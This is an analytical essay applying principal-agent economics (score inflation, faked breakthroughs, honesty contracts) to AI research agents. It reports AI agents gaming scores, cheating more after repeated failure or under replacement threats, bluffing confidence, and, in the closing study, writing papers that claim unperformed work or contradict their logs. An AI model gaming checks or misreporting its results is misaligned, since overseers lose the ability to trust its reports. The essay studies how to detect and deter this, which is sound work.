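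The Agent in their model knows whether its project is good. The Principal sees only a running measure X. If the project is good, X follows

dX = μ dt + σ dB,

the Brownian process of the earlier sections. If the project is bad, X has no trend of its own, but the Agent can secretly imitate a share α of the good trend, so that

dX = αμ dt + σ dB.

An Agent with a bad project earns u + (1 − α)c a month while the project lasts and nothing afterwards, so full imitation lowers its earnings by c a month. The Principal wants to keep good projects and end bad ones, and the measure matters to her only as information. She can end a project only at moments that arrive at random, as board meetings might.

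Suppose the catalyst firm gets a monthly score that averages 3 for a good project and 0 for a bad one, with noise of 6, so the signal-to-noise ratio ψ is 0.5. The project's real earnings have the same averages, but the firm won't see them until much later. The firm gets a chance to stop about once a month.

### How imitation slows learning

The Principal learns from the difference between the two trends. With imitation, that difference shrinks from μ to μ − αμ. Dividing by the noise gives an effective signal-to-noise ratio of

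ψ(1 − α).

The time needed to tell good projects from bad ones is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio. At α = 0.8, the ratio falls to a fifth of its value without inflation, so telling them apart takes 25 times as long. Good and bad catalyst projects would be two standard errors apart after 400 months instead of 16.

If the score is honest, a total of X after t months adds (X − 1.5t)/12 to the log odds that the project is good. A Principal who expects this imitation with α = 0.8 should instead add (X − 2.7t)/60. The score then has to average more than 2.7 a month, rather than 1.5, to raise her belief, and each extra point counts for a fifth as much.

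A bad project with 80% imitation has an average score of 2.4 a month. A Principal who expects the imitation still becomes slightly more pessimistic, because 2.4 is below 2.7. But it is well above 1.5, so a Principal who assumes there is no imitation becomes steadily more confident.

| Imitation the Principal expects | Actual imitation | Median belief in a bad project after one year | After two years |
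|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| None | 80% | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 80% | None | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The firm that gives up at a belief of 0.147 and declares success at 0.95 passes 4.4% of bad projects when scores are not inflated, but 69% when they are inflated and it takes them at face value. A firm that expects the inflation avoids this error, but it needs 25 times as long to recognise a good project, even though that project's score is not inflated.

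### Why imitation peaks at the cutoff

So far α has been fixed. In the model the Agent chooses it, and the Principal works out what the Agent will choose.

She can't expect the Agent to imitate fully. If she did, she would treat every movement of the score as noise, and the Agent would save its money by not imitating at all. So she always gets some information from the score.

Suppose she expects imitation at α. Raising imitation from nothing to full would then lift the log-odds by ψ²(1 − α) a month. If D is what a one-unit rise in the log-odds is worth to the Agent, the Agent is willing to imitate part of the trend only when

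c = ψ²(1 − α)D, or 1 − α = c/(ψ²D).

When D is so small that the benefit of imitation wouldn't cover its cost even with an unsuspecting Principal, α is zero. As D grows, α rises towards 1. The Agent gains most from a better reputation at the Principal's cutoff, where a small change in her belief decides whether the project survives. If imitation were low there, the Agent would gain by imitating more. When the Principal expects heavy imitation, she reacts less to the score, which lowers the benefit of imitating until it equals the cost.

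Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium in which behaviour depends smoothly on the current belief. The Principal stops at her first opportunity once her belief is below a cutoff. A sufficiently impatient Agent never imitates. A more patient Agent doesn't imitate while its reputation is good, imitates more and more as the belief falls towards the cutoff, and then stops as termination becomes nearly certain. The researchers call the middle phase a "scramble-to-rescue" effect.

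Suppose u and c are both 1 a month and both parties discount at 0.1 a month. The Agent would manipulate the score unless it discounted at more than about 0.35 a month. Solving the equations for the catalyst gives a cutoff of 0.28, compared with 0.19 if the Agent couldn't manipulate the score.

| Belief that the project is good | Imitation by an Agent with a bad project | Average score the firm expects |
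|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 2.10 |
| 0.60 | 0% | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 8% | 1.62 |
| 0.40 | 34% | 1.80 |
| 0.30 | 72% | 2.41 |
| 0.28 (the cutoff) | 83% | 2.63 |
| 0.24 | 0% | 0.72 |

The last column shows the expected score, averaged over good and bad projects. A falling belief lowers this score because the project is more likely to be bad, but it also leads to more imitation, which raises the score. Near the cutoff the second effect is larger, so the firm expects a higher score from a project it is about to end than from one it thinks is 70% likely to be good.

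The firm already expects such a rise, so its belief improves only if the score exceeds that higher expectation. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the expected score always rises just before the cutoff if the Agent imitates at all and chances to stop come often enough.

They point to several companies whose figures looked strong shortly before investors lost faith. The Chinese coffee chain Luckin reported a 470% rise in items sold in the third quarter of 2019, and its share price fell 75% in April 2020 when it admitted to fabricating sales data. Theranos, the blood-testing company, claimed annual revenue of $100 million in 2014, a thousand times the real figure. These cases fit the prediction, but testing it would also require companies whose growth was real despite suspicion, and companies that failed without reporting a strong quarter shortly beforehand.

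### A better measure can leave the Principal worse off

Less noise always helps if the Agent can't respond. When the Agent can inflate the measure, the effective ratio is ψ(1 − α), which by the equation for α equals c/(ψD) wherever the Agent imitates. If D stayed the same, doubling ψ would halve the effective ratio, and the Principal would learn a quarter as fast. In the full equilibrium D changes too, so the effect of less noise depends on how easily she can stop.

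| Signal-to-noise ratio ψ | Peak imitation | Cutoff with manipulation | Monthly value of the plan without manipulation | Monthly value with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.27 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.4 | 68% | 0.27 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.28 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 0.33 | 1.76 | 1.50 |

A project that the firm never stops is worth 1.50 a month. At ψ = 0.2 the score is so noisy that the Agent gains little by inflating it. At ψ = 1 the score would be an excellent guide to the project if the Agent didn't inflate it, so an Agent with a bad project imitates a good one almost perfectly near the cutoff. The firm therefore gains almost nothing from the more precise measure, and would do better with one less than half as precise.

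Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, as the noise disappears, the outcome depends on how often chances to stop come. If they come at a rate above r₁c/u, where r₁ is the Agent's discount rate, the Principal's payoff falls to what it would be with no information. If they come at a lower rate, she learns the truth almost at once. In the catalyst example, the threshold is one chance every ten months.

The no-information result is slightly odd because the Principal keeps learning. If she starts pessimistic, her belief jumps either to near certainty that the project is bad or to just below the break-even belief of one third. If she starts optimistic, her belief moves more and more slowly as it approaches one third. It never crosses one third in either case, so nothing she learns changes what she does.

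A yes-or-no decision seems to be an important part of the cause. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) finds the same paradox in a one-off setting, where an evaluator approves or rejects an applicant after seeing a noisy test score. A precise test makes effort a more reliable way to pass. When precision is already high, luck affects few results, so further precision mainly makes it worthwhile for more unqualified applicants to prepare. In a variant where the reward rises smoothly with an applicant's estimated quality, everyone games the test harder, but a more precise test is still more informative.

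Si and Zhou also show why an evaluator may be unable to avoid the problem. If she chooses the test's precision in private, she will always use the most precise test available, because her choice can no longer affect the applicants' effort, and applicants anticipate this. A firm that owned a better benchmark would find it just as hard to convince an Agent that it would judge the work by the worse one.

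### Very patient players

In the models without manipulation, a patient Principal searches longer and makes fewer mistakes. When the Agent can manipulate the measure, the outcome depends on who is patient. If only the Principal becomes very patient, imitation stays bounded, so she waits until she is nearly certain and gets almost the full value of knowing the truth. If only the Agent becomes very patient, the monthly cost of imitation matters little compared with a long future, and the Principal learns nothing useful.

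If both become patient at comparable rates, the outcome favors the Agent. In the limit she keeps any project she initially thinks is more than one third likely to be good and ends any other at once, as if the measure didn't exist. Ekmekci and colleagues attribute this to her inability to promise that she won't use future scores against the Agent. Economists call this a ratchet effect, as when workers hide how productive they are because good results lead to tougher targets.

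*Reputation and Screening in a Noisy Environment with Irreversible Actions* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2020), an earlier paper by two of the same economists, has a similar limit. In its model, time moves in periods and the Agent can imitate several kinds of reputation. When both sides are very patient, the Principal learns something, but any learning that affects her payoff happens almost immediately, so waiting for more data after that gains her almost nothing.

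This bleak result depends on how closely a bad project can imitate a good one. *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024) lets both kinds of Agent inflate the measure, but assumes that a gap remains when they push equally hard. As everyone becomes patient, both kinds push as hard as they can, but the decision-maker can wait and acts only when nearly certain. For a research project, the outcome depends in practice on whether gaming can add the last few points as easily as the first. If a bad catalyst program could never get past 80% of the good trend, a patient enough firm would eventually detect it, though it would need 25 times as much data.

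### Does an AI agent behave like this Agent?

The model's Agent knows that its project is bad, pays to imitate a good one, and wants the project to continue. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists similar conditions under which scheming would be rational for an AI system: a goal that may differ from the Principal's, private information, and awareness of oversight. Current systems meet these conditions unevenly.

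Agents judge their own chances of success poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances before, during and after a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but several became more overconfident as a long task went on. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that measures of an agent's uncertainty midway through long research tasks are of limited use for predicting failure.

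Training can change this. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and results fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A Principal would want an agent to have this skill so that it could warn her of likely failures, but the skill also gives the agent the private knowledge that the model's Agent exploits.

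An Agent that doesn't know its project is bad can still inflate the score, but it would then inflate the scores of good projects too, and the simple comparison between an honest trend and an imitated one would no longer hold. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) notes that the assumption that the Agent knows its type suits a relatively established firm. In AI research, the assumption may better suit a company that sells an agent's services, because the company has seen the system succeed and fail on many similar projects.

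Little probably deters an AI agent from gaming. Gaming uses some computing time and perhaps risks detection, but any other deterrent has to come from the agent's training or instructions. As c goes to zero in the equation above, α goes to 1 wherever reputation has any value. Instructions seem to raise c somewhat. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), all five models cheated less when the prompt explicitly forbade it, though none stopped entirely.

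The evidence for a wish to continue is weaker. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies ideas from criminology to AI cheating. Among the three models that cheated, the cheating rate was about the same under a threat of shutdown (67%) as without pressure (68%), but repeated failure and criticism raised it to 86%. The researchers hadn't preregistered these exploratory comparisons. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Claude and Gemini cheated less when told they would be replaced if they lost.

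Cheating that grows with failure could still look like an attempt to avoid termination. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes an internal state in language models that tracks how badly a task is going, and concludes that cheating becomes more likely the longer an agent works on a task it keeps failing. In one model, Qwen, the state subsided after the model cheated. Under both accounts, a falling score would lead to manipulation, but the economic Agent gives up once termination is nearly certain, while an agent driven by accumulated failure has no reason to. A laboratory could test which account fits by varying the stopping rule while keeping the record of failures the same.

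Training rewards may produce the pattern in the economic model even if the agent has no wishes. If developers reward whatever keeps a score above the level at which they cancel runs, they select for agents that inflate the score near that level. *Breaking Bad* raises a related concern, that rewarding cheating on hard or impossible tasks could strengthen the link between failure and cheating. For now, the economic model is a safer guide to what such training may eventually produce than to how today's agents react to a particular rule. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) similarly argues that because AI sellers in a marketplace respond to the wording of prompts, a rule designed against a perfectly rational opponent may not affect them.

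### Slower decisions and binding promises

The Agent gains from imitation only because it can postpone termination, so the Principal can weaken the motive by stopping less readily. Suppose the catalyst firm could end the project about once a year instead of once a month. At ψ = 0.5, an Agent with a bad project would stop imitating altogether, and the plan's value would rise from 1.55 to 1.57 a month. At ψ = 1, some imitation would remain, but the value would rise from 1.50 to 1.62. The firm would keep bad projects for longer but still gain, because its scores would be informative again, and a better measure would again be valuable.

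The delay works only if the board can't meet early. If it could call an extra meeting after a bad quarter, it would be back to the monthly case. The model assumes that chances to stop come at random, so it doesn't show how well a known annual review date would work. If failure itself provokes AI agents to cheat, as *Breaking Bad* suggests, longer runs on hopeless projects would also produce more cheating.

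Ekmekci and colleagues leave the best contract as an open problem. They suggest other remedies without working them out: a deadline or grace period that the Principal can't revise, pay or investment tied to performance, and large fines. A fine raises c. For the Principal to learn the truth quickly with monthly chances to stop and almost no noise in the score, full imitation would have to cost the Agent more than ten times what it earns while imitating. An AI system can't pay a fine, though its seller could.

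Committing in advance to a rule for using the score can help without slowing anything down. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a decision-maker who sets an allocation, such as a budget, in proportion to a score. Agents differ in both quality and gaming ability, and they game the score more when the budget depends on it more. In one example, the data would justify a budget sensitivity of 1 to the score if agents did not game it. Once agents respond to that rule by gaming, the data no longer support it, and a decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the sensitivity settles at 0.7.

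She does better still by committing to a sensitivity of about 0.6 and sticking to it, even though the resulting data would justify 0.75. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, her average squared error at a sensitivity of 1 is 87% of what it would be without the score. It falls to 30% at 0.7 and 27% at 0.6, so most of the gain comes from recognising the manipulation, and the commitment adds a little more.

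For a yes-or-no decision, the equivalent promise is a fixed standard. Si and Zhou show that an evaluator who can announce a pass mark in advance and keep to it sets a higher one than she would choose after seeing the scores. The higher mark deters all the unqualified applicants from trying, but it also rejects some good ones. When she can commit in this way, more precision always helps her. *A Tenure-Clock Problem* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) instead examines the value of committing to a date, as universities do when they must promote or dismiss a lecturer by a deadline.

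A Principal who cannot bind herself to her promises may still get Agents to reveal private information if she deals with several of them. In *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024), everyone can see when she breaks a promise to one Agent, and the others then reveal nothing more. If the players are patient enough, the Agents reveal either all their private information, one after another, or none of it. A company that runs many AI agents could have this kind of reputation with the firms that supply them. Copies of a single system would not discipline the company in this way unless they knew how it had treated the other copies.

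## What happens when the agent can fake the success that ends the search?

A breakthrough ends the search, so an Agent that fabricates one may leave the Principal with no further results to wait for, whereas after an inflated score she still waits for the next one.

Suppose the Agent on the catalyst project makes up successes at a rate of 0.1 a month, whether the project is good or bad. The firm can't tell these reports from real ones, and the income that would settle the matter won't arrive until much later. Reported successes come at a rate of 0.6 a month from a good project and 0.1 from a bad one, so each report multiplies the odds that the project is good by six, whereas without fabrication a single report would make the firm certain that it is good.

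A success on the first day now raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.86. Without a success, the odds still halve about every six weeks, because the two rates still differ by 0.5. After four months without one, the belief is 0.12, and a success then raises it only to 0.45.

| Months before the first reported success | Belief just before | Belief just after | Chance that the success is real |
|---|---|---|---|
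| 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 27% |

The last column is lower than the one before it because the Agent on a good project fabricates successes too. From the third month on, a reported success is more likely to be false than real.

In the original plan, the firm gives up after just under five months, when the odds are 1 to 12. A success at that moment raises the odds to 1 to 2, a belief of exactly one third, which is the break-even belief. That success would therefore be worth nothing to a firm that had to commit permanently to the project.

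The chance that a bad project produces at least one false success in five months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. If half of all projects are good, about 29% of the ones the firm declares successful are bad, but the firm would think they were all good if it didn't suspect fabrication.

### Why stopping makes the error worse

When the Principal observes a noisy stream of progress, a lucky month raises her belief that the project is good, and later months bring it back down. Her belief is also corrected in Keller and Rady's model, where bad projects occasionally succeed by chance, because she keeps counting successes after the first. A false success does lasting damage when she stops counting after it, because later results can no longer correct her belief.

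Suppose an agent fabricates a success on the first day of a bad project. If the firm keeps counting successes after the first, its best policy is to give up when its belief that the project is good falls to 0.098. With no further reports, the belief takes eight months to fall there from 0.86, and the mistake costs the firm 5.5 months of safe income after discounting. A firm that commits to the project at the first success runs it forever and loses the equivalent of ten months of safe income.

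| What the firm does | Value of the plan per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody fabricates successes | 1.75 |
| Doesn't suspect fabrication and commits at the first success | 1.65 |
| Expects fabrication, commits at the first success and gives up after 3.9 months without one | 1.66 |
| Expects fabrication and keeps counting after the first success | 1.71 |

Knowing that the agent may fabricate successes helps the firm very little if the first reported success still ends the search. The firm can then only shorten the search, so that it receives fewer late reports, which are mostly false. If it instead keeps counting successes after the first report, it recovers more than half of the loss from fabrication.

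If the first success ends the search, the firm can't keep counting successes, and a false success can also end a good project. On a good catalyst project, one in six first successes would be false, and in those cases the firm would stop looking for a catalyst the Agent could still have found.

### When no bonus can buy honesty

The Agent in this example fabricates successes at a fixed rate, but a real agent's rate would depend on what the Principal pays. In *The importance of being honest*, Klein (2016) asks whether the Principal can pay the Agent to be honest when she can never tell a real success from a false one.

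Klein's Agent divides its time among three arms. It can idle, which brings it a private benefit but no successes. It can fake, which produces convincing successes at a known rate λ0. Or it can test the hypothesis honestly, which produces successes at a rate λ1 if the hypothesis is true and none if it is false. The Principal sees when each success occurs but not which arm produced it. Only the first honest success has value to her. The Agent has no money, so she can't fine it.

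If faking produces successes at least as fast as testing a true hypothesis does, no contract will keep the Agent honest. The proof constructs a way of cheating that the Principal can't distinguish from honest work. Suppose both rates are 0.5 a month and the Agent's belief in the hypothesis is 0.5. Honest testing would then bring a success at an expected rate of 0.25 a month. The Agent can match that by faking half the time and idling the other half.

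As time passes without a success, an honest Agent would grow more pessimistic and succeed less often, so the cheating Agent fakes less and idles more. After the first success, it replaces any remaining honest work with just enough faking to produce successes at the same rate. The Principal sees successes with the same frequency and timing as she would from an honest Agent, so she pays the same wages on average. The Agent also benefits from idling, so it prefers to cheat. This holds for any contract, so a larger bonus or a more elaborate payment schedule would make no difference.

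### Paying only for later successes

Suppose instead that faking is slower, producing successes at a rate of 0.25 a month, while honest work on a true hypothesis still produces them at 0.5. A bonus for the first success also fails here. When the Agent's belief in the hypothesis is 0.5, faking and honest work are equally likely to earn the bonus. Its belief only falls from there, and at 0.12 faking is about four times as likely to earn it.

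In Klein's solution, the first success brings the Agent no payment, only a chance to earn a reward by producing several more within a short time. An Agent whose first success was real knows that the hypothesis is true and that more successes will come, while one that faked it has learned nothing about the hypothesis, so its belief p is unchanged.

Let w be the value of that chance to an honest Agent. A faker that now starts working honestly has only a probability p of being in the same position, so the chance is worth about pw to it. Before the first success, the Agent therefore compares

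honest testing: 0.5p × w a month,

faking: 0.25 × pw a month.

Honest testing is worth twice as much to the agent as faking, however likely it thinks a real success is. Under the simple bonus, pessimism made faking attractive, but here it lowers the value of both options by the same proportion.

This works only if a faker can't earn the reward by continuing to fake, so the number of further successes matters. Here is how that number separates the two kinds of Agent if they have one month to produce the successes.

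| Further successes required | Chance for an honest Agent that knows the hypothesis is true | Chance for an Agent that fakes all month | Belief above which a faker would do better to turn honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 2.6% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.22% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 0.013% | 0.08 |

Each additional success nearly doubles the honest Agent's relative advantage, because a true hypothesis produces successes twice as fast as faking. If the Principal ends the search before the Agent's belief falls below 0.24, three further successes are enough. The period for earning them has to be short, or a faker could profit by idling through it.

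Klein proves that every optimal contract makes faking so unattractive that the Agent would rather idle. The Principal therefore has to pay only enough to keep it from idling, as she would if faking were impossible. Since the possibility of faking costs her nothing, she would pay nothing for a second opinion on whether a success is real.

### A very large bonus and a short search

Suppose idling is worth 1 a month to the Agent and the first honest success is worth 26 to the Principal. Both discount at a rate of 0.1 a month and start with a belief of 0.5. If the Principal did the work herself, she would search for just under five months, as in the original example.

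Under the best contract, an Agent that succeeds on the first day must expect to receive 9.8. Of this, 4.0 compensates it for working instead of idling that day, and 2.0 for the idle time it could have had later. The other 3.7 is what Klein calls a procrastination rent. A success today ends the Agent's chance of earning the reward tomorrow, so the Principal has to pay it extra not to wait.

The Agent collects the bonus only if three more successes follow within a month, which happens 1.4% of the time even when the hypothesis is true. The bonus must therefore be more than 600, even though the discovery is worth 26.

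A longer search increases the procrastination rent on every earlier day, so the Principal's best response is to end it after 2.3 months, when the belief that the project is good has fallen to 0.24. She then drops 32% of good projects, compared with 8% if she did the work herself. This loss would be the same if every success were certain to be real.

She could avoid it by hiring a series of Agents, each for a very short time, provided each one saw how much work the earlier ones had done. None would have a later reward to wait for, and the search would again last five months.

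### Which of these assumptions fit an AI agent?

Klein presents the contract as exploring what is possible in theory and doesn't expect to see incentives this steep in practice. The nearest real example in the article is professional sport, where the most lucrative contracts tend to go to athletes who have already won many times.

The assumption about speed matters most. An AI agent that writes and runs its own experiments can often make up a result in less time than it needs to run one. Faking then produces a success faster than testing a true hypothesis does, and by Klein's first result no bonus will make the agent honest. Before she could use the contract, the Principal would have to make convincing fakes slower to produce, which she can do with a check that catches most fakes. Such a check is very valuable if it brings the rate of convincing fakes below λ1, but it adds nothing in Klein's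 model if the rate was already lower.

Successes must also be repeatable. A working catalyst can produce good results in many batches, but proving the same theorem again wouldn't show that a mathematician was honest. A series of related theorems might provide that evidence if a real insight behind one made the others easier to prove.

Klein also assumes that the Agent cares only about its average reward. A person would want extra pay for the risk of such a rare payment, so honesty would cost more, and the possibility of faking would probably add to the total cost. Training that maximises average reward is closer to the assumption, and the developer can make the reward as large as they like because it is only a number. But an honest system would receive the bonus after only about one in 70 real discoveries, so it would have few examples to learn from.

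In the model, the Agent also gives up the same benefit of idling whether it fakes success or works honestly. Klein notes that the conclusion would fail if faking took much less effort than honest work, and for an AI agent it often does.

The Agent might also save up fake successes. Klein shows that an Agent with an honest success never gains by reporting it late, but leaves open what happens if the Agent can hide a fake one and choose when to reveal it. An AI system that had prepared four fakes could release them all within a month and look exactly like an honest system with a true hypothesis.

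Overconfidence, which is common in AI agents, would do less harm. An agent that thought its project had a 60% chance when the true figure was 12% would still find honest work twice as rewarding as faking. But the agent has to understand that a success it faked is no evidence about the hypothesis.

### Bonuses without a binding promise

The Principal must also keep her promise after the first success, when she already has everything she wanted. In *Our distrust is very expensive*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2019) study what happens when she can't commit to this. One of their examples is a pharmaceutical company that employs a scientist. A good scientist gets research ideas at random times, some strong and some weak, and a bad one never gets any. Only the scientist knows which kind he is and whether he has an idea. The company decides in each period whether to keep him on.

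A drug trial based on a strong idea always succeeds, one based on a weak idea sometimes does, and one based on no idea always fails. The company wants its scientist to run trials only on strong ideas. But the scientist wants to keep his job, and a single success would prove that he is good. A good scientist therefore also runs trials on weak ideas, and sometimes runs them with no idea at all.

If the company would lose money on a scientist who tried every weak idea, it hires nobody, even when it is almost certain that the scientist is good and he would need to hold back only occasionally to make hiring him worthwhile. This result assumes that the two cooperate fully once he has proved himself. Without that assumption, he can behave efficiently, but only under the threat that cooperation would sometimes break down even after the company knew he was good.

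Bonuses for successful trials don't help, contrary to Klein's result. Klein's Principal fixes the whole schedule of payments in advance, whereas this company decides what to pay after it sees each outcome. Unlike Klein's Agent, the scientist also knows from the start whether he can succeed. Deb and colleagues find that a longer trial period can help, because the scientist has less need to prove himself immediately if the company commits to several periods at a time.

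The prospect of future work doesn't guarantee honesty either. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that reports how confident it is of completing a task and a user who then decides whether to delegate the task. If the user's trust is high enough to survive one failure, the agent bluffs about hard tasks no matter how much it values future work. At a lower level of trust, it bluffs about only some hard tasks. If the agent then values future work more, that changes how often the user forgives a failure, but not how often the agent bluffs.

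### When the early successes are suspect

*Make it 'til you fake it* (Boleslavsky and Taylor, 2024) removes the limit on how fast the Agent can fake success. A real project takes an uncertain amount of time, while a fake is instant but has some cost. An ethical Agent submits only real projects, while a strategic Agent is willing to submit a fake. The Principal wants to approve real projects and reject fakes.

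In Boleslavsky's *Waiting for Fake News*, the Agent fakes because it is impatient for its reward. The game therefore begins with a phase of doubt, during which a strategic Agent may fake at any moment and the Principal randomly approves or rejects submissions. After this phase, the distortions disappear.

A simple version of the problem uses the catalyst's figures. Suppose everyone knows that a catalyst exists and that honest work finds it in two months on average. Half of all Agents are strategic. The Agent gains 10 from approval and loses 1 by faking. A real catalyst is worth 26 to the Principal, and she loses 26 if she approves a fake. A rejection is final, and both the Agent and the Principal discount future payoffs at a rate of 0.1 a month.

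A strategic Agent would fake on the first day if she approved everything, because 9 now is better than the 8.3 it could expect from waiting for a real catalyst. It wouldn't if she rejected everything submitted that day. In equilibrium both randomise for 1.4 months, and half of the submissions in that time are fake. She approves 95% of submissions at first and all of them by the end. By then every strategic Agent that has found nothing real has submitted a fake, so she can trust whatever comes later.

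During the phase of doubt, the Principal's expected loss from a submission equals her expected gain. Boleslavsky and Taylor likewise find that she benefits only from submissions made after that phase. In the example, she expects 4.7 from the project, compared with 21.7 if faking were impossible.

In the arithmetic at the start of this section, late successes were suspect because the firm doubted the project. The longer it went without a reported success, the less likely a real one became, while fakes kept coming at the same rate. Here the only doubt is whether the Agent is honest. An impatient cheat would have submitted something by now, so the lack of a submission is evidence that the Agent is honest.

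Boleslavsky and Taylor consider three remedies. The first is a binding promise to reject some early work. Under the best such rule, a strategic Agent fakes at one particular time, and the Principal approves the fake. She knows that anything submitted earlier is real, but she rejects some of it anyway, because otherwise the Agent would fake sooner.

In the example, she would reject 17% of submissions on the first day and gradually fewer until 5.4 months, when a strategic Agent with nothing to show would submit its fake. By then, 93% of Agents would have found a real catalyst. Her expected payoff would be 18.1, close to four times what she gets without the promise. But she would have to reject catalysts she knew were real, and when the time came she would be tempted to accept them.

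The second remedy is for the Principal to give the decision to someone more cautious. Suppose a proxy regards approving a fake as four times as bad as she does. It approves a submission only if the chance that it is real is at least 80%, so a strategic Agent has to fake less often to have a chance of approval. The phase of doubt lengthens to 5.5 months, but only one in five submissions during it is fake. The Principal now gains from early submissions too, and her expected payoff rises to 11.8. The proxy needs no binding promise about individual cases because it acts on its own preferences.

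The third option is a costly test before approval. Testing deters fakes without rejecting real work, which also makes honest work more attractive to the Agent. Boleslavsky and Taylor find that the frequency of testing may rise and then fall over time, so the earliest submissions aren't necessarily the ones to test most often.

### When the Agent fakes to avoid being stopped

The Agent in *Waiting for Fake News* has a different motive and fakes success because the Principal is about to give up. The paper's examples include a start-up running out of time to build a prototype and a police officer who thinks a suspect is probably guilty but has only circumstantial evidence.

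Suppose the catalyst firm must choose between keeping its old process, worth 60, and building a new plant, worth 100 if the catalyst works at full scale and nothing if it doesn't. The firm and the Agent would agree on the choice if they knew whether the catalyst would work, but both think there is a 55% chance that it will. The new plant's expected value is therefore 55, so the firm would keep the old process. The Agent would build, because the old process is worth only 50 to it.

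There is an 80% chance that a decisive result is obtainable, in which case it arrives at a rate of 0.5 a month. If the Agent couldn't fake it, the firm would wait up to 2.4 months and keep the old process if no result had arrived by then. That plan is worth 62.5, compared with 60 for deciding at once.

Suppose one Agent in five can fake a favourable result at any time. At first, such an Agent doesn't want to, because it would also like to know whether the plant will work. But if it knew the firm would stop at 2.4 months, it would fake a result just before then. The firm would expect this and ignore a result that arrived at that point, so the Agent would have to fake one a little earlier, and the firm would have less reason to wait.

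By this reasoning, the trouble starts earlier, at a soft deadline of 1.1 months. Until then, the Agent doesn't fake success and the firm doesn't stop. Between 1.1 and 2.4 months, the Agent may fake success and the firm may give up at any moment.

A favourable result in the first 1.1 months proves that the catalyst works. A favourable result just after the soft deadline raises the firm's belief in the catalyst only to 0.71. Later results are more credible because most agents that could fake a result have already done so, and by 2.4 months a favourable result is again proof. The firm builds the plant whenever it gets a favourable result, since even 0.71 is above the 0.60 it needs.

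The plan is now worth 62.0 to the firm, the same as if no Agent could fake and the firm had stopped at 1.1 months. If more than 51% of Agents could fake, the firm would gain nothing by waiting instead of deciding at once.

An AI agent's motive therefore affects when a Principal should be most suspicious. Training that rewards quick results would lead an agent to fake early, as in the model of Boleslavsky and Taylor. An agent has a reason to fake late if it knows its computing budget is running out and its reward depends on having a result to show. The evidence that some models cheat more after repeated failure also points to late fakes.

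The remedies also depend on the motive. When the Agent is afraid of being stopped, the Principal can gain by promising to trust it. If the firm commits to accept any favourable result up to and including the deadline at 2.4 months, the Agent has no need to fake earlier, so it waits for real news and fakes at the deadline only if none has come. The firm knowingly builds some plants on false evidence, but the plan is worth 62.2, slightly more than without the promise. Boleslavsky proves that this promise always helps if waiting was worthwhile without it.

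The firm could also let the Agent make the whole decision, even though the Agent knows no more about the catalyst than the firm does. The Agent would wait 2.9 months for news and then build the plant if none came. This is worth 61.0 to the firm. If the firm decides for itself, it gets more than that when one Agent in five can fake success, but only 60 when over half can.

The last possibility is an intermediary whose preferences lie between those of the firm and the Agent, such as a grand jury that worries less than a prosecutor about the cost of a trial. Unlike the cautious proxy, this more sympathetic decision-maker waits longer before giving up, which moves the soft deadline back and extends the time during which every result is real. After the soft deadline, however, the intermediary may continue when the firm would rather stop. Boleslavsky shows that shifting the decision-maker's preferences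 slightly toward the Agent's still benefits the firm whenever waiting was worthwhile to begin with.

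## How often do AI research agents report successes that are not real?

The catalyst example assumed that the Agent fabricates successes at a rate of 0.1 a month. Researchers have begun to measure how often real AI research agents report something false, and their figures range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted.

A false report can be an honest mistake, as when an agent copies a number from the wrong file. It can come from gaming, as when a program passes a test without solving the problem the test stands for. Or the agent may have made up the result without running the experiment. The economic models treat honest mistakes like the lucky successes of a bad project. They occur at a rate that doesn't depend on what the Principal pays, and she can allow for them once she knows the rate. In the same models, gaming and invention respond to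 incentives, so a larger bonus can make them more common. A false claim in a finished paper often looks the same whichever way it arose.

### Papers on open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. The topics ranged from quantum computing to plasma physics, and as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published the follow-ups. Nine AI agents each received the original papers, their code and data, and a written list of the scientists' requirements for each follow-up. Each agent had to run the experiments and write a paper for every topic, with no time limit, which produced 135 papers.

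An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared every paper with the agent's code and logs four times. It failed 114 papers, or 84%, on integrity. A paper had to satisfy every item on the integrity list, so a single wrong description of the method could fail it. This strictness explains few of the failures, because 104 papers would still have failed if they had needed to satisfy only 90% of the items.

| Problem the judge found | Papers, out of 135 |
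|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
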